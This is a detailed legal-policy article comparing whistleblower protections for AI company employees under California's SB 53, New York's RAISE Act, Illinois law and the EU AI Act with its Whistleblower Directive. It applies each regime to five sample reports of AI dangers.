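That list also omits a change in what an employee must believe. In July the employee needed only reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a catastrophic risk. By September the employee needed reasonable cause to believe that those activities posed a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" resulting from such a risk. The July wording would also have protected warnings about risks that threatened only property.

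Sunny Gandhi of Encode told the San Francisco Public Press that the companies wanted to limit who was protected because they feared bad publicity and the loss of trade secrets. Gandhi accepted that protecting too many people would lead some to use the law unfairly. The experts Newsom had appointed, however, recommended covering all employees, contractors and third parties. Wiener said he could not recall many details of the late amendments, and his office declined to say who had asked for them.

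Three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, still objected to a special whistleblower rule for AI. They argued that existing law is clear because it protects reports of illegal acts, whereas people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a "specific and substantial danger". They had a point about the wording, which is as hard for employees to apply as for employers. But California's existing law did not protect reports of dangers that involved no illegal act. Anthropic supported the bill, including its whistleblower clause, while acknowledging that it was not perfect.

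At least one difference in the final text favors employees, and Wiener intended it. He told the September hearing that "whistleblower protections do apply to smaller models as well", although the companies' main duties no longer did (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). That is why the Labor Code refers to foundation models and the Business and Professions Code refers to frontier models.

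Wiener was less certain about the limits of the definition. When asked for the worst scenarios he had in mind, he mentioned weapons and attacks on banks or the electric grid. He then brought up models that had encouraged children to kill themselves, and said this "may or may not fall into the definitions in this bill". The Assembly passed SB 53 the next day, 57 to 7. The Senate followed on 13 September, and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

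### New York's change from 100 to 50

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, which defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. An early draft also protected employees and contractors who reported dangers, and fined employers up to $10,000 per violation. The sponsors removed that clause before the bill passed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still described it as part of the bill in September, apparently because it was working from an earlier draft.

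The June bill required companies to report some incidents before anyone was hurt, if the incidents gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". OpenAI and Leading the Future lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to bring the bill into line with California's SB 53. Leading the Future is a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. City & State New York, quoted by the San Francisco Public Press, reported that Hochul sent legislators a draft that crossed out the whole bill and replaced it with language "taken nearly verbatim" from the California bill.

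The bill's sponsors, Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, negotiated to keep some stronger provisions, including the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and presented it as a common standard with California. The replacement text of March 2026 adopted California's definition, which halved New York's casualty figure. The lower figure did not directly help employees in New York, because the act has no whistleblower clause.

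### Illinois: HB 3506 and SB 315

Illinois had a broader proposal, HB 3506, before it adopted California's model in SB 315. HB 3506 set a higher casualty figure, but its definition was wider in almost every other respect. The risk had to be only "non-trivial", whereas SB 315 requires it to be "material". Several incidents could count together, and any crime that required intent, recklessness or gross negligence could count. Harm that a person caused using a model also counted if the developer's activities had made it substantially easier or more likely. SB 315 might cover a risk of 60 deaths, which was too few for HB 3506, but it probably excludes a risk of 500 deaths spread over many separate incidents, which HB 3506 would have covered.

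HB 3506 would also have protected every employee of a developer, its corporate officers, and any contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks, while SB 315 protects only covered employees. HB 3506's danger clause was narrower, though. It would have protected only reports to the Attorney General, and only if the critical risk was "unreasonable or substantial". SB 315's definition of catastrophic risk follows California's so closely that Illinois legislators probably copied the figure of 50 from it.

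## Which reports are protected in each of the three states?

In all three states, employees can report that their company has broken the law, and the new AI acts create many duties that a company can breach. The states differ more on warnings about dangers that don't involve a violation of the law. California protects these warnings only if the danger results from a catastrophic risk. New York relies on its general whistleblower law. Illinois has both a clause like California's and a general law like New York's.

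Employees can't choose the state whose law protects them best. California's Labor Code, for example, covers only people whose employment contracts fall under California law, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

### California's two routes

Section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code, which SB 53 added, lets a covered employee report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, but only if the danger results from a catastrophic risk. New York's law uses nearly the same phrase, "substantial and specific danger," without requiring a link to catastrophic risk. Because California requires that link, every test in its definition of catastrophic risk applies.

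The violation route is older and open to any employee. Section 1102.5, as FindLaw reproduces it, protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe they are disclosing a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. An employee who mistakes lawful conduct for a violation and complains about it may still have a claim (Young, 2026, *What Happens with False Whistleblower Claims?*). SB 53 leaves this route open to employees who are not "covered employees," so a recruiter or an accountant at an AI company can use it to report a breach of SB 53.

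Section 1102.5 is also wider in ways unrelated to catastrophes. It protects employees who refuse to take part in something illegal, and those whom the employer only suspects of reporting. It also forbids employers to punish a whistleblower's relatives who work for them. Section 1107.1 has no rule about relatives. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this could discourage people in the Bay Area from reporting, because spouses there often both work in AI.

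But section 1102.5 has an exception for an employer's action against an employee who breaches the confidentiality of "trade secret information", and AI companies may well regard unpublished test results and details of a model's training as trade secrets. Section 1107.1 has no such exception, and it protects covered employees who report either dangers or violations of SB 53. If a safety researcher and an accountant send the Attorney General the same confidential document as evidence of the same violation, the accountant takes the greater risk.

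### The duties a company can breach

An employee can use the violation route only if the company has broken a rule. These are the main rules in the three AI acts.

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, except as noted |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovering it | Within 72 hours of concluding, or having facts to support a reasonable belief, that it happened | Within 72 hours of having facts to support a reasonable belief that it happened |
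| Report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers, from 1 January 2028 |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
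| Make no such statement about following the framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
| Publish a transparency report when releasing a new model | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Undergo an independent audit every year | No duty | No duty | Large developers, from 1 January 2028 |

The states can fine only large developers for breaching these duties. But a smaller frontier developer that hides a critical safety incident still breaks the law, so its employees are protected if they report the violation.

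Outsiders can't always tell which companies these duties apply to. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information, and only OpenAI as a large frontier developer. The list is probably longer now. An engineer who helped train a model may know better than outsiders whether its training used more than 10^26 operations.

Reporting deadlines also affect what employees can report. In California, a company normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. An employee who goes to the state before then may have no violation to report, and would need the danger route or the 24-hour rule. In New York and Illinois, the wait will be only three days. Employees may also be unable to tell whether the company has reported an incident, because it files the report confidentially. The Institute thinks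 this gives companies a reason to tell staff when they have filed a report, since a worried employee might otherwise report the company for failing to report the incident.

### Reporting a broken promise

The framework duty can let an employee report a problem without estimating casualties. Suppose a company promises in its framework that outside biologists will test every new model for weapons assistance before release, then releases a model without the tests. An engineer can report this as a violation using the published framework and evidence that nobody ran the tests. If the engineer reported it as a danger instead, they would have to judge how much the model helps a weapon-maker, whether the same information is in a library, and how many people a single attack might kill.

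Employees can also report minor breaches. A large developer must "comply with" its framework, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that publishes them five weeks after the change has broken the law. Any employee in California may report that breach, though one who warns that a model could kill 40 people might have no protection.

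The weakness of this route is that the company writes the promises. SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must address, including capability thresholds, outside assessment and security for model weights, but it requires only a description of how the company "approaches" them. It doesn't set a minimum number of tests or a level of risk at which a release must stop. A promise to "consider testing where appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise to test every model, and since a broken promise can now cost up to $1 million, lawyers have a reason to prefer the vaguer wording. New York's version is slightly stricter because the final text from the New York State Senate requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic.

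A company can also change a promise that has become inconvenient. It must publicly explain any material change, which may embarrass it, but no state agency has to approve the change. Because the company has 30 days to publish the change, an employee who compares its conduct with the version on its website may be reading an outdated one. Companies may also redact the published version to protect trade secrets or security.

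The definition of catastrophic risk limits this route too. SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks, so a company has no duty to include promises about smaller dangers. If it includes some anyway, perhaps about self-harm or election fraud, its lawyers could argue that those promises are not legally part of the framework and that ignoring them breaks no law.

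The ban on false statements depends less on what the company chose to put in its framework. It covers any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, whether in a safety report, a blog post or an interview, unless the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The Institute for Law & AI considers this the first protection for AI employees who correct what their companies say about their safety frameworks, although it covers only corrections made to the authorities, not public ones. A company can reduce its exposure by saying less, but SB 53 still requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new model.

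### Who is a covered employee?

Only covered employees can use California's danger route. These are employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute thinks they probably include most employees whose work relates to AI safety, though it calls the question open.

A biologist who tests models for knowledge of weapons is almost certainly covered. Coverage is less clear for a product manager who sets release dates, or a researcher who finds a dangerous ability while working on something else. "Responsible for" might refer to a person's job description or to what they do in practice. Daniel Kokotajlo's job at OpenAI was to forecast AI progress, and lawyers could argue either way about whether that counts as assessing the risk of a critical safety incident.

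A notice from their employer may help employees tell whether they are covered. SB 53 requires frontier developers to notify covered employees of their rights, either by displaying a notice at work or by writing to each of them at least once a year and having them acknowledge it. A company that writes to them individually has to decide who is covered, so anyone who has had to acknowledge such a notice has good evidence that the company considered them covered. Someone who received nothing may still be covered, because the statute determines who is covered, regardless of whom the company notifies.

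The limit can exclude people with the best evidence. An employee who compiles the company's transparency reports may know that one is false, but compiling reports may not count as managing the risk of an incident. That employee can still use section 1102.5, subject to its trade-secret exception.

Contractors can't use either route. But California requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, so its law relies partly on people it does not protect. The Institute suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract could ask a court to treat them as an employee. An outside evaluator who tests models for several companies would have a much weaker case.

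SB 53 does not mention former employees. It bars a frontier developer from enforcing a contract that prevents a "covered employee" from making a protected disclosure. But it is unclear whether someone who signed an agreement on leaving, as OpenAI asked Kokotajlo to do, is still a covered employee a month later.

### Where an employee can send a report

A covered employee in California can report a danger to the authorities or to someone inside the company, and doesn't have to try the company first. The list of authorities is short and not entirely clear. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* asks whether "Attorney General" means the state's or the federal one, and whether a member of Congress is a "federal authority".

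The first question probably makes no difference. The US Attorney General is a federal authority anyway, and another part of SB 53 requires the Attorney General to report to the California Legislature on employees' disclosures, which suggests that the term means the state official. The second question could matter to an employee who would rather speak to a senator's office than to an agency.

Employees can report violations to more recipients than they can report dangers. Section 1102.5 protects reports of violations to any government or law enforcement agency, so an employee may tell the Office of Emergency Services about a violation even though that office is not a listed recipient for reports of danger. Covered employees can also call a whistleblower hotline run by the state Attorney General, who refers calls to the appropriate authority.

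Inside the company, employees may report to someone with authority over them or to a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. For a danger report, that colleague must also be a covered employee. A post on a staff message board fits this description poorly. Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Every quarter, they must share the reports with officers and directors, except any officer or director whom a report accuses.

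Neither California route protects an employee who goes to the press, even about a danger to thousands of people.

A protected report may also achieve very little. The Institute for Law & AI points out that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company is dangerous but has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. The Attorney General can, however, take a large developer to court if an employee reports a violation. Even an employee who is confident that a danger is catastrophic therefore has another reason to check whether the company has broken a rule.

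### New York's general law

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects employees who tell a supervisor or a public body about an employer's activity, policy or practice that they reasonably believe is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to the public. The version that FindLaw lists as current in January 2026 doesn't require a minimum number of casualties, harm from a single incident or specific behavior by an AI model. Employees don't need to work on safety to be protected.

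The law also covers more people than California's. It includes former employees, and independent contractors who work for the business and are not themselves employers, so a freelance red-teamer would probably qualify. The public bodies it lists include Congress, state legislatures, courts, regulators and the police, and reports to individual members of Congress or their staff count. Section 740 also protects employees who object to a dangerous practice or refuse to take part in it, even if they don't report it to anyone outside.

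Not every worry about AI qualifies. A researcher who says only that the company is moving too fast has not identified a "specific" danger. The Institute for Law & AI reads New York's law as covering significant harm to even one person, but an employer could argue that a threat to one person is not a danger to the "public". A threat to 40 people should fit the law's wording much more easily.

Unlike California's law, Section 740 requires employees to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to correct the problem before going to a public body. The law makes exceptions for an imminent and serious danger to the public, a danger to a minor's welfare, a risk of physical harm to anyone, and when the employee reasonably believes that the supervisor would destroy evidence or already knows and won't act. An engineer whose manager has read the test results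 and dismissed them could rely on the last exception, but one who goes straight to the state because the manager seems unsympathetic might lose protection.

The RAISE Act will expand what employees in New York can report when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Because the act preserves rights under other laws, an employee who reports that a company missed a deadline or broke its framework will be reporting a violation under section 740. The act rules out private lawsuits over its own violations, but an employee fired for a report would sue under section 740 instead. Employees may already have an argument for reporting some of these breaches, because section 740 defines "law" to include any duly enacted state statute, which could cover a breach of California's SB 53 by a company with staff in New York.

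New York does less to help employees report. Neither section 740 nor the RAISE Act requires an anonymous internal channel or expressly bans contracts that prevent employees from speaking.

### Illinois's overlapping laws

Illinois rewrote its Whistleblower Act shortly before regulating frontier AI. The earlier version protected reports of violations if they were made in official proceedings or to government agencies. Since 1 January 2025, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0867* has extended protection to reports made inside the company, and to reports of any practice that "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". The current text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Retaliation for certain disclosures prohibited*, sets no casualty threshold. Employees need only a good-faith belief and, unlike under New York's law, do not have to tell a supervisor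 first.

Employees in Illinois may report to a government or law enforcement agency, a supervisor, a principal officer or a board member, among others. The act also covers many contractors. It excludes a contractor only if the person is free from the company's control, does work outside its usual business or away from its premises, and has an independently established trade or business. A contractor who tests models under a company manager's direction should therefore count as an employee, but the owner of an independent testing firm who works from the firm's own office probably would not.

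The AI act adds two protections from 1 January 2027. Section 20 largely copies California's section 1107.1, including its limit to covered employees and its reference to catastrophic risk. The act also amends the Whistleblower Act to forbid employers from retaliating against any employee for disclosing "in good faith any violation" of the AI act.

That amendment could protect more reports than its drafters intended. The Whistleblower Act's main provisions each specify who may receive a report, but the amendment does not. Read literally, it could protect an employee who tells a journalist that the company has broken the AI act. An employer would argue that the rest of the Whistleblower Act is about reports to officials and managers, and that legislators would have mentioned the press if they had meant to include it. An employee should not count on winning with the literal reading, but no comparable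 argument is available in California or New York. Even read literally, the amendment covers only violations, so it would not protect someone who told a newspaper about a lawful danger.

Section 20, by contrast, may be weaker than it looks. The Illinois General Assembly left out the provisions that let a California employee bring a claim under section 1107.1, and stated that nothing in the AI act creates a private right to sue over its violations. The act doesn't list retaliation among the violations that lead to a fine, either. A covered employee who is fired for warning of a catastrophic risk would therefore probably have to sue under the Whistleblower Act, which doesn't require the risk to be catastrophic. So in Illinois the definition matters mainly for the extra rights in section 20, such as the anonymous channel and the ban on contracts that prevent reports.

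### Five reports in three states

The table applies these laws to five reports that an employee might make to a state agency after 1 January 2027. It assumes that the employee has good evidence and, in New York, has told a supervisor or has a valid reason not to.

| Report | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Managers ignore tests showing that a model gives expert help with a biological weapon | Probably, for a covered employee; for others, only if the company has broken a law or its framework | Yes | Yes |
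| (b) A model could kill up to 40 people in one accident | No, unless there is also a violation | Probably | Probably |
| (c) Criminals could direct a model in a cyberattack costing over $1 billion | Not as a danger; possibly as a violation | Only if people would be in danger or the company has broken a law | Same as New York |
| (d) The company falsely states that outside experts tested a model for weapons risks | Yes, for any employee | Yes | Yes |
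| (e) A chatbot causes psychological harm to many users, one at a time | No, unless there is also a violation | Probably | Probably |

SB 53 is meant for cases like the ignored weapons tests, and a covered employee has a strong claim. An engineer from another team who sees the same results has to identify a violation. The company may have violated its framework, which SB 53 requires to describe how the company applies safeguards after its assessments. But if the framework allows managers to overrule the testers, the engineer may have nothing to report.

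The danger to 40 people falls below the casualty figure, so the company has no duty to cover it in its framework, and the protection for reporting violations is unlikely to help unless some other safety law applies. California also protects reports of unsafe working conditions, but CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act*, a notice to staff at a state university, describes that protection as concerning employee safety or health. That protection might help if the 40 people worked for the company, but not if they were patients in a hospital that used its model.

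The human-directed cyberattack is the hardest of the five to report in any state. In California, it fails the definition because a person is overseeing the model. Even if it met the definition, a purely financial loss may not endanger public health or safety. This second problem also arises in New York and Illinois, whose general laws have no $1 billion alternative. An attack on a hospital or the power grid would be different in those two states because people could die.

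California might protect employees better than the other two states once an attack has begun. Section 1102.5 refers to "a violation of state or federal statute" without specifying that the employer must have committed it, so an employee who told the police that a customer was using the model to break into banks would arguably be reporting a violation. New York's and Illinois's general laws refer to an activity, policy or practice of the employer, so an employee there would have to present the company's failure to stop the customer as the company's own practice.

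All three states protect an employee who reports that a company made a false statement about testing its model for weapons risks, and the employee doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous. If the company instead lied about testing for racial bias or risks to children, the statement would not concern catastrophic risk, and the employee would have to find another law that the lie broke, perhaps one on consumer protection.

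Psychological harm is probably the most realistic of the five. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026 had raised child-safety concerns about a product launch, although the company denies that the two were connected. In California, an employee who raises such concerns has to connect them to a suspected violation. In New York, objecting to the launch could be enough if the employee reasonably believed it posed a substantial and specific danger to public health. An employee who feared for minors could also go to a public body without telling a supervisor first. MultiState reports that New York enacted rules for chatbots in 2025, so the employee might also have a violation to report.

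## Does EU law spare the employee the calculation?

An employee in the European Union who reports a danger from an AI model does not have to estimate how many people it might kill, because neither the EU's AI Act nor its whistleblower law sets a casualty or damage figure for reports. The employee has to ask whether the company has broken EU law or is about to. That question is often easier to answer, because the AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to deal with large-scale dangers. But it can be just as hard when the company has studied a danger and decided to accept it.

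### "Systemic risk" and the number 10^25

The AI Act's closest equivalent to "catastrophic risk" is "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the Act's definitions, gives the term three elements:

1. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning abilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models.
2. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
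3. It must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", for example from a model into the products that other companies build on it.

Unlike the US definitions, the EU definition does not require a single incident or list what the model has to do. Harm that reaches users one at a time can count, and so can an attack that a person directs. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of the risks that providers must address, including cyberattacks, models that escape human control, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. It also lists harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which have no equivalent in the US definitions.

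But the EU's wording is vague too. The Act doesn't specify how large an impact must be to count as "significant", or how far a risk must spread to count as "at scale". It also requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and which risks meet that test changes as models improve. If weaker models can do the same harm, a company could argue that the risk isn't specific to those capabilities.

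The only fixed number in these provisions is used to classify models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the US states' threshold. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that providers can contest this presumption. The Commission can also designate other models based on criteria listed in its guidance, such as tested capabilities, number of users and access to tools.

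The number therefore affects which duties a company has, but not who may report. Providers of smaller general-purpose models must still document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. An employee can report a breach of those duties too.

The Act's coverage is less clear for models that stay inside a company. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the rules can still apply to internal use that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. The Act might therefore cover a model that helps run a company's public chatbot but not one that only researchers experiment on, whereas California's definition covers both.

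### What the company must do

*Article 55* of the AI Act sets duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The Act defines a provider as a company that develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider must test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and "assess and mitigate" systemic risks from its development, sale or use. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists a fourth duty, to maintain adequate cybersecurity.

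Under California's law, how a company must manage a danger depends mostly on its own framework. In the EU, a company that finds a systemic risk and does nothing about it breaches Article 55, whatever its internal policies allow.

However, Article 55 doesn't specify how low the risk must fall. Suppose a company finds that its model can help a beginner make a nerve agent, adds a filter, and judges the remaining risk acceptable. An engineer who has seen people get around the filter would have to argue that the company has not mitigated the risk enough. Making that argument takes technical and legal judgment, but the engineer wouldn't have to forecast how many people would die.

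The threshold for a "serious incident" is much lower than any in the US definition of catastrophic risk. One death or serious harm to one person's health is enough. The term also covers serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The harm counts even if the AI system led to it only indirectly.

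But the harm must have happened, so a near miss doesn't count. It may also be hard to tell when a general-purpose model has "indirectly" caused someone's death. The European Commission's draft guidance (2025) on reporting serious incidents covers high-risk AI systems, a separate category in the Act, and expressly excludes incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk. Article 55 also sets no fixed deadline. It requires a report "without undue delay", which is harder for an employee to check than New York's 72 hours.

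The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, with a chapter on safety and security. Under *Article 55*, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. That gives companies a reason to sign, but the code is not law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and says that following one does not create a presumption of compliance.

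A company that breaks a commitment in the code may therefore not have broken the AI Act. An employee who knows that the company skipped a promised test should report that it failed to evaluate the model as Article 55 requires, and cite the broken promise as evidence.

### How the Whistleblower Directive protects a report

The AI Act has almost no whistleblower rules of its own. Instead, Article 87 (reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87* page) applies an older EU law, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), to people who report infringements of the Act. This directive, usually called the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards that each member state has to write into its own law.

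The Directive defines "breaches" as acts or omissions that are unlawful or that "defeat the object or the purpose" of the rules. Suppose a company runs the required adversarial tests but tells its testers to avoid every technique known to get past the model's safeguards. The company could claim to have tested the model, but an employee could report that it had defeated the purpose of testing.

An employee can report a breach before it happens. The Directive covers reasonable suspicions about actual breaches, potential breaches that are "very likely to occur", and attempts to conceal breaches. An engineer who learns that managers will release an untested model on Friday can report it before then, but a general worry that the company will cut corners next year is probably too remote.

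The Directive also has no equivalent of California's "covered employee". It gives the same protection to safety researchers, recruiters, self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, and people who work for a company's contractors or suppliers. An outside red-teamer would qualify, though neither of California's routes protects one. Former staff and job applicants can also qualify, and the ban on retaliation extends to colleagues and relatives who might suffer for someone else's report.

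These people may report inside the company or directly to a national authority or an EU body such as the AI Office. The Directive requires private companies with at least 50 workers to set up an internal reporting channel.

Going public is possible too, within limits. The Directive protects a person who tells the press or the public in any of these situations:

- They have already reported to an authority, and nobody took appropriate action in time, which normally means within three months.
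- They reasonably believe that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
- They reasonably believe that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success, for example because someone might destroy the evidence.

This comes close to the last request in the 2024 open letter, and may go further. A researcher in the EU who reasonably believes that an illegal release is about to cause irreversible harm might not have to try another channel first.

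Contracts are also less of an obstacle. A person who reports under the Directive does not violate a confidentiality agreement if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach of EU law. The same applies to trade secrets. No agreement can waive these rights, so a non-disparagement clause like the one OpenAI gave Kokotajlo could not lawfully prevent such a report. The Directive does not protect someone who commits a crime, such as hacking, to get the information.

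In court, the employee has to show only that they made the report and then suffered some harm, such as dismissal. The court must then presume that the employer was retaliating unless the employer proves it had a good reason.

### Dangers that break no rule

The Directive's protection depends on a breach. To qualify, a person must reasonably believe both that the information is true and that it falls within the Directive's scope. Someone who warns of a grave danger but accepts that the company has complied with every rule does not meet the second condition. Even the provision on going public, which refers to danger, requires the danger to come from a breach.

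Article 55 leaves fewer such cases than California's law, but some remain. One is a dangerous model that a company uses only for research. Another is a specialized model, such as one that only designs proteins, which may not count as "general-purpose." The Directive also leaves national rules on classified information in place, which could stop an employee from reporting on secret government work.

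The amending regulation created another gap, at least for now, by postponing the main requirements for high-risk AI systems. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for some systems, including those for remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for those that are part of regulated products. An engineer who finds that such a system would fail the requirements can't yet report a breach of them. The employer could argue that a breach more than a year away is not "very likely", especially if the company still has time to fix the problem.

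Member states may protect more than the Directive requires, for example by covering reports of any serious danger, as New York does.

### The AI Office's reporting channel

The AI Office opened its own whistleblower channel on 24 November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page, people with a professional connection to a provider can stay anonymous while they report in any EU language, attach documents, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists contractors, shareholders and managers among the intended users.

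*EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), describes how the office handles reports. AIWI is a non-profit that Koch runs, and it advised on the channel's policies. Three staff members receive all reports, and they need the whistleblower's consent to pass on identifying information. The office commits to confirming receipt within seven days and reporting back on its investigation within three months, or six at most. AIWI notes that it can't verify how well this works in practice.

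The channel accepts a wider range of reports than the law protects. The Commission's instructions, which AIWI quotes, invite reports about practices that may violate the Act and about "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, describes the channel similarly but adds safety to the list. An employee could reasonably conclude that any serious danger is safe to report. The office may well read a report about a lawful danger and keep the sender's name confidential, but the Directive may not help if the employer works out who sent it. An employer can sometimes do so because few people knew about a particular test result.

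Employees in the United States face a similar problem. AIWI notes that an employee in California can use the channel but doesn't get EU protection against retaliation, which requires a contract governed by the law of an EU country. California's protection for reporting dangers doesn't help either, because it doesn't cover reports to foreign regulators. AIWI suggests that some US employees might qualify for whistleblower protection through the Securities and Exchange Commission if their company misled its shareholders, but that requires a separate procedure and probably a lawyer.

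### When protection began, and why the country matters

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. But the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025) quotes the Commission as saying that protection against retaliation would cover reports about the AI Act only from 2 August 2026. So for the first eight months of its whistleblower channel, the AI Office invited reports that the law did not clearly protect.

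AIWI disagreed with the Commission about those months. It argued that the AI Act is a product-safety law and that the Directive already covered product safety. Both agreed that the Directive protected some reports about AI if they also concerned a breach of another law on its list, such as one on consumer protection or personal data. The dispute now matters mainly to people who reported before August 2026.

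The amending regulation didn't delay this protection. It changed dozens of provisions of the AI Act, but it left Article 87, Article 55 and the definitions of systemic risk and serious incident unchanged and kept 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on the same day. The regulation also gave employees one more kind of AI system to report by banning, from 2 December 2026, those that produce sexual images of real people without their consent.

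National law is a bigger source of uncertainty. Member states had to write the EU's Directive into their own law by 17 December 2021, more than two years before the AI Act existed. A country that protects reports of any breach of EU law would not have needed to change its law to cover the AI Act. But if a country copied the Directive's list of laws as it stood in 2021, its own list won't include the AI Act unless the country has since added it. The EU amended the Directive when it passed its laws on digital markets and crypto-assets, but for the AI Act it relied on Article 87 of that Act.

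An employee in a country with an outdated list would argue that the AI Act, as a regulation, applies directly in every member state, so Article 87 fills the gap. The employer would answer that Article 87 only points to a directive, and that directives bind governments, not private companies. The employee's argument seems better, since Article 87 would otherwise achieve very little in that country, but relying on it would be risky.

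Countries can also differ on whether companies and national authorities must accept anonymous reports and on what compensation courts can award. An engineer in Dublin and a colleague in Paris who send the AI Office the same document may therefore have different rights if their employer dismisses them.

### The same five reports under EU law

The table applies EU law to the five reports from the three-state comparison. It assumes that the employee works in an EU country whose law covers the AI Act, that the report goes to the AI Office, and that the company sells a model with systemic risk in the EU.

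| Report | Rule the company may have broken | Does EU law protect the report? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Managers ignore tests showing that a model gives expert help with a biological weapon | Duty to mitigate systemic risks | Yes |
| (b) A model could kill up to 40 people in one accident | Duty to mitigate, if the risk is systemic; perhaps product-safety law | Possibly |
| (c) Criminals could direct a model in a cyberattack costing over $1 billion | Duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks | Probably, if the company has done too little about it |
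| (d) The company falsely states that outside experts tested a model for weapons risks | Duty to evaluate the model; perhaps consumer law | Probably, if the testing was inadequate |
| (e) A chatbot causes psychological harm to many users, one at a time | Duty to mitigate; ban on harmful manipulation; duty to report serious incidents | Probably |

The ignored weapons tests are the easiest case, because the company knows about a type of risk that the Commission has named, and it has done nothing to mitigate that risk. Any employee or contractor who has seen the results can report this, even if their job doesn't involve safety.

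No casualty figure excludes the danger to 40 people, but the risk must still be systemic. If the cause is a flaw in a model that hundreds of factories use, the danger could spread through the value chain, and a company that ignored it would probably be in breach. If the cause is the way one factory has connected the model to its own equipment, the risk may not be systemic, and the postponed rules on high-risk systems don't apply yet. Workplace-safety law may not help either, because it isn't on the Directive's list, and the Commission is only required to consider adding it. The position would be clearer after an accident, since a single death can be a serious incident that the company has to report.

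EU law improves most on the state laws when people direct a cyberattack. The Commission names cyber offence as a systemic risk, whether or not a person approves each step. The employee doesn't have to show that anyone could die, although a purely financial loss would still need a significant effect on the EU market. But the company's duty is to assess and mitigate the risk, and it may have done both. An employee who reports only that criminals could misuse the model therefore hasn't described a breach. The employee should also explain what the company failed to do, such as test the model's hacking ability or block accounts that it knew were attacking banks.

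A report about the false statement is the only one that all three states protect more clearly than the EU does, because they ban false statements about catastrophic risk and Article 55 has no equivalent ban. If nobody tested the model properly, the employee can report the missing tests, and can report the statement as an attempt to conceal them. But if the company's own staff tested the model well and the company lied only about the outside experts, it may not have broken Article 55. The employee would then need to rely on another law, perhaps one against misleading consumers.

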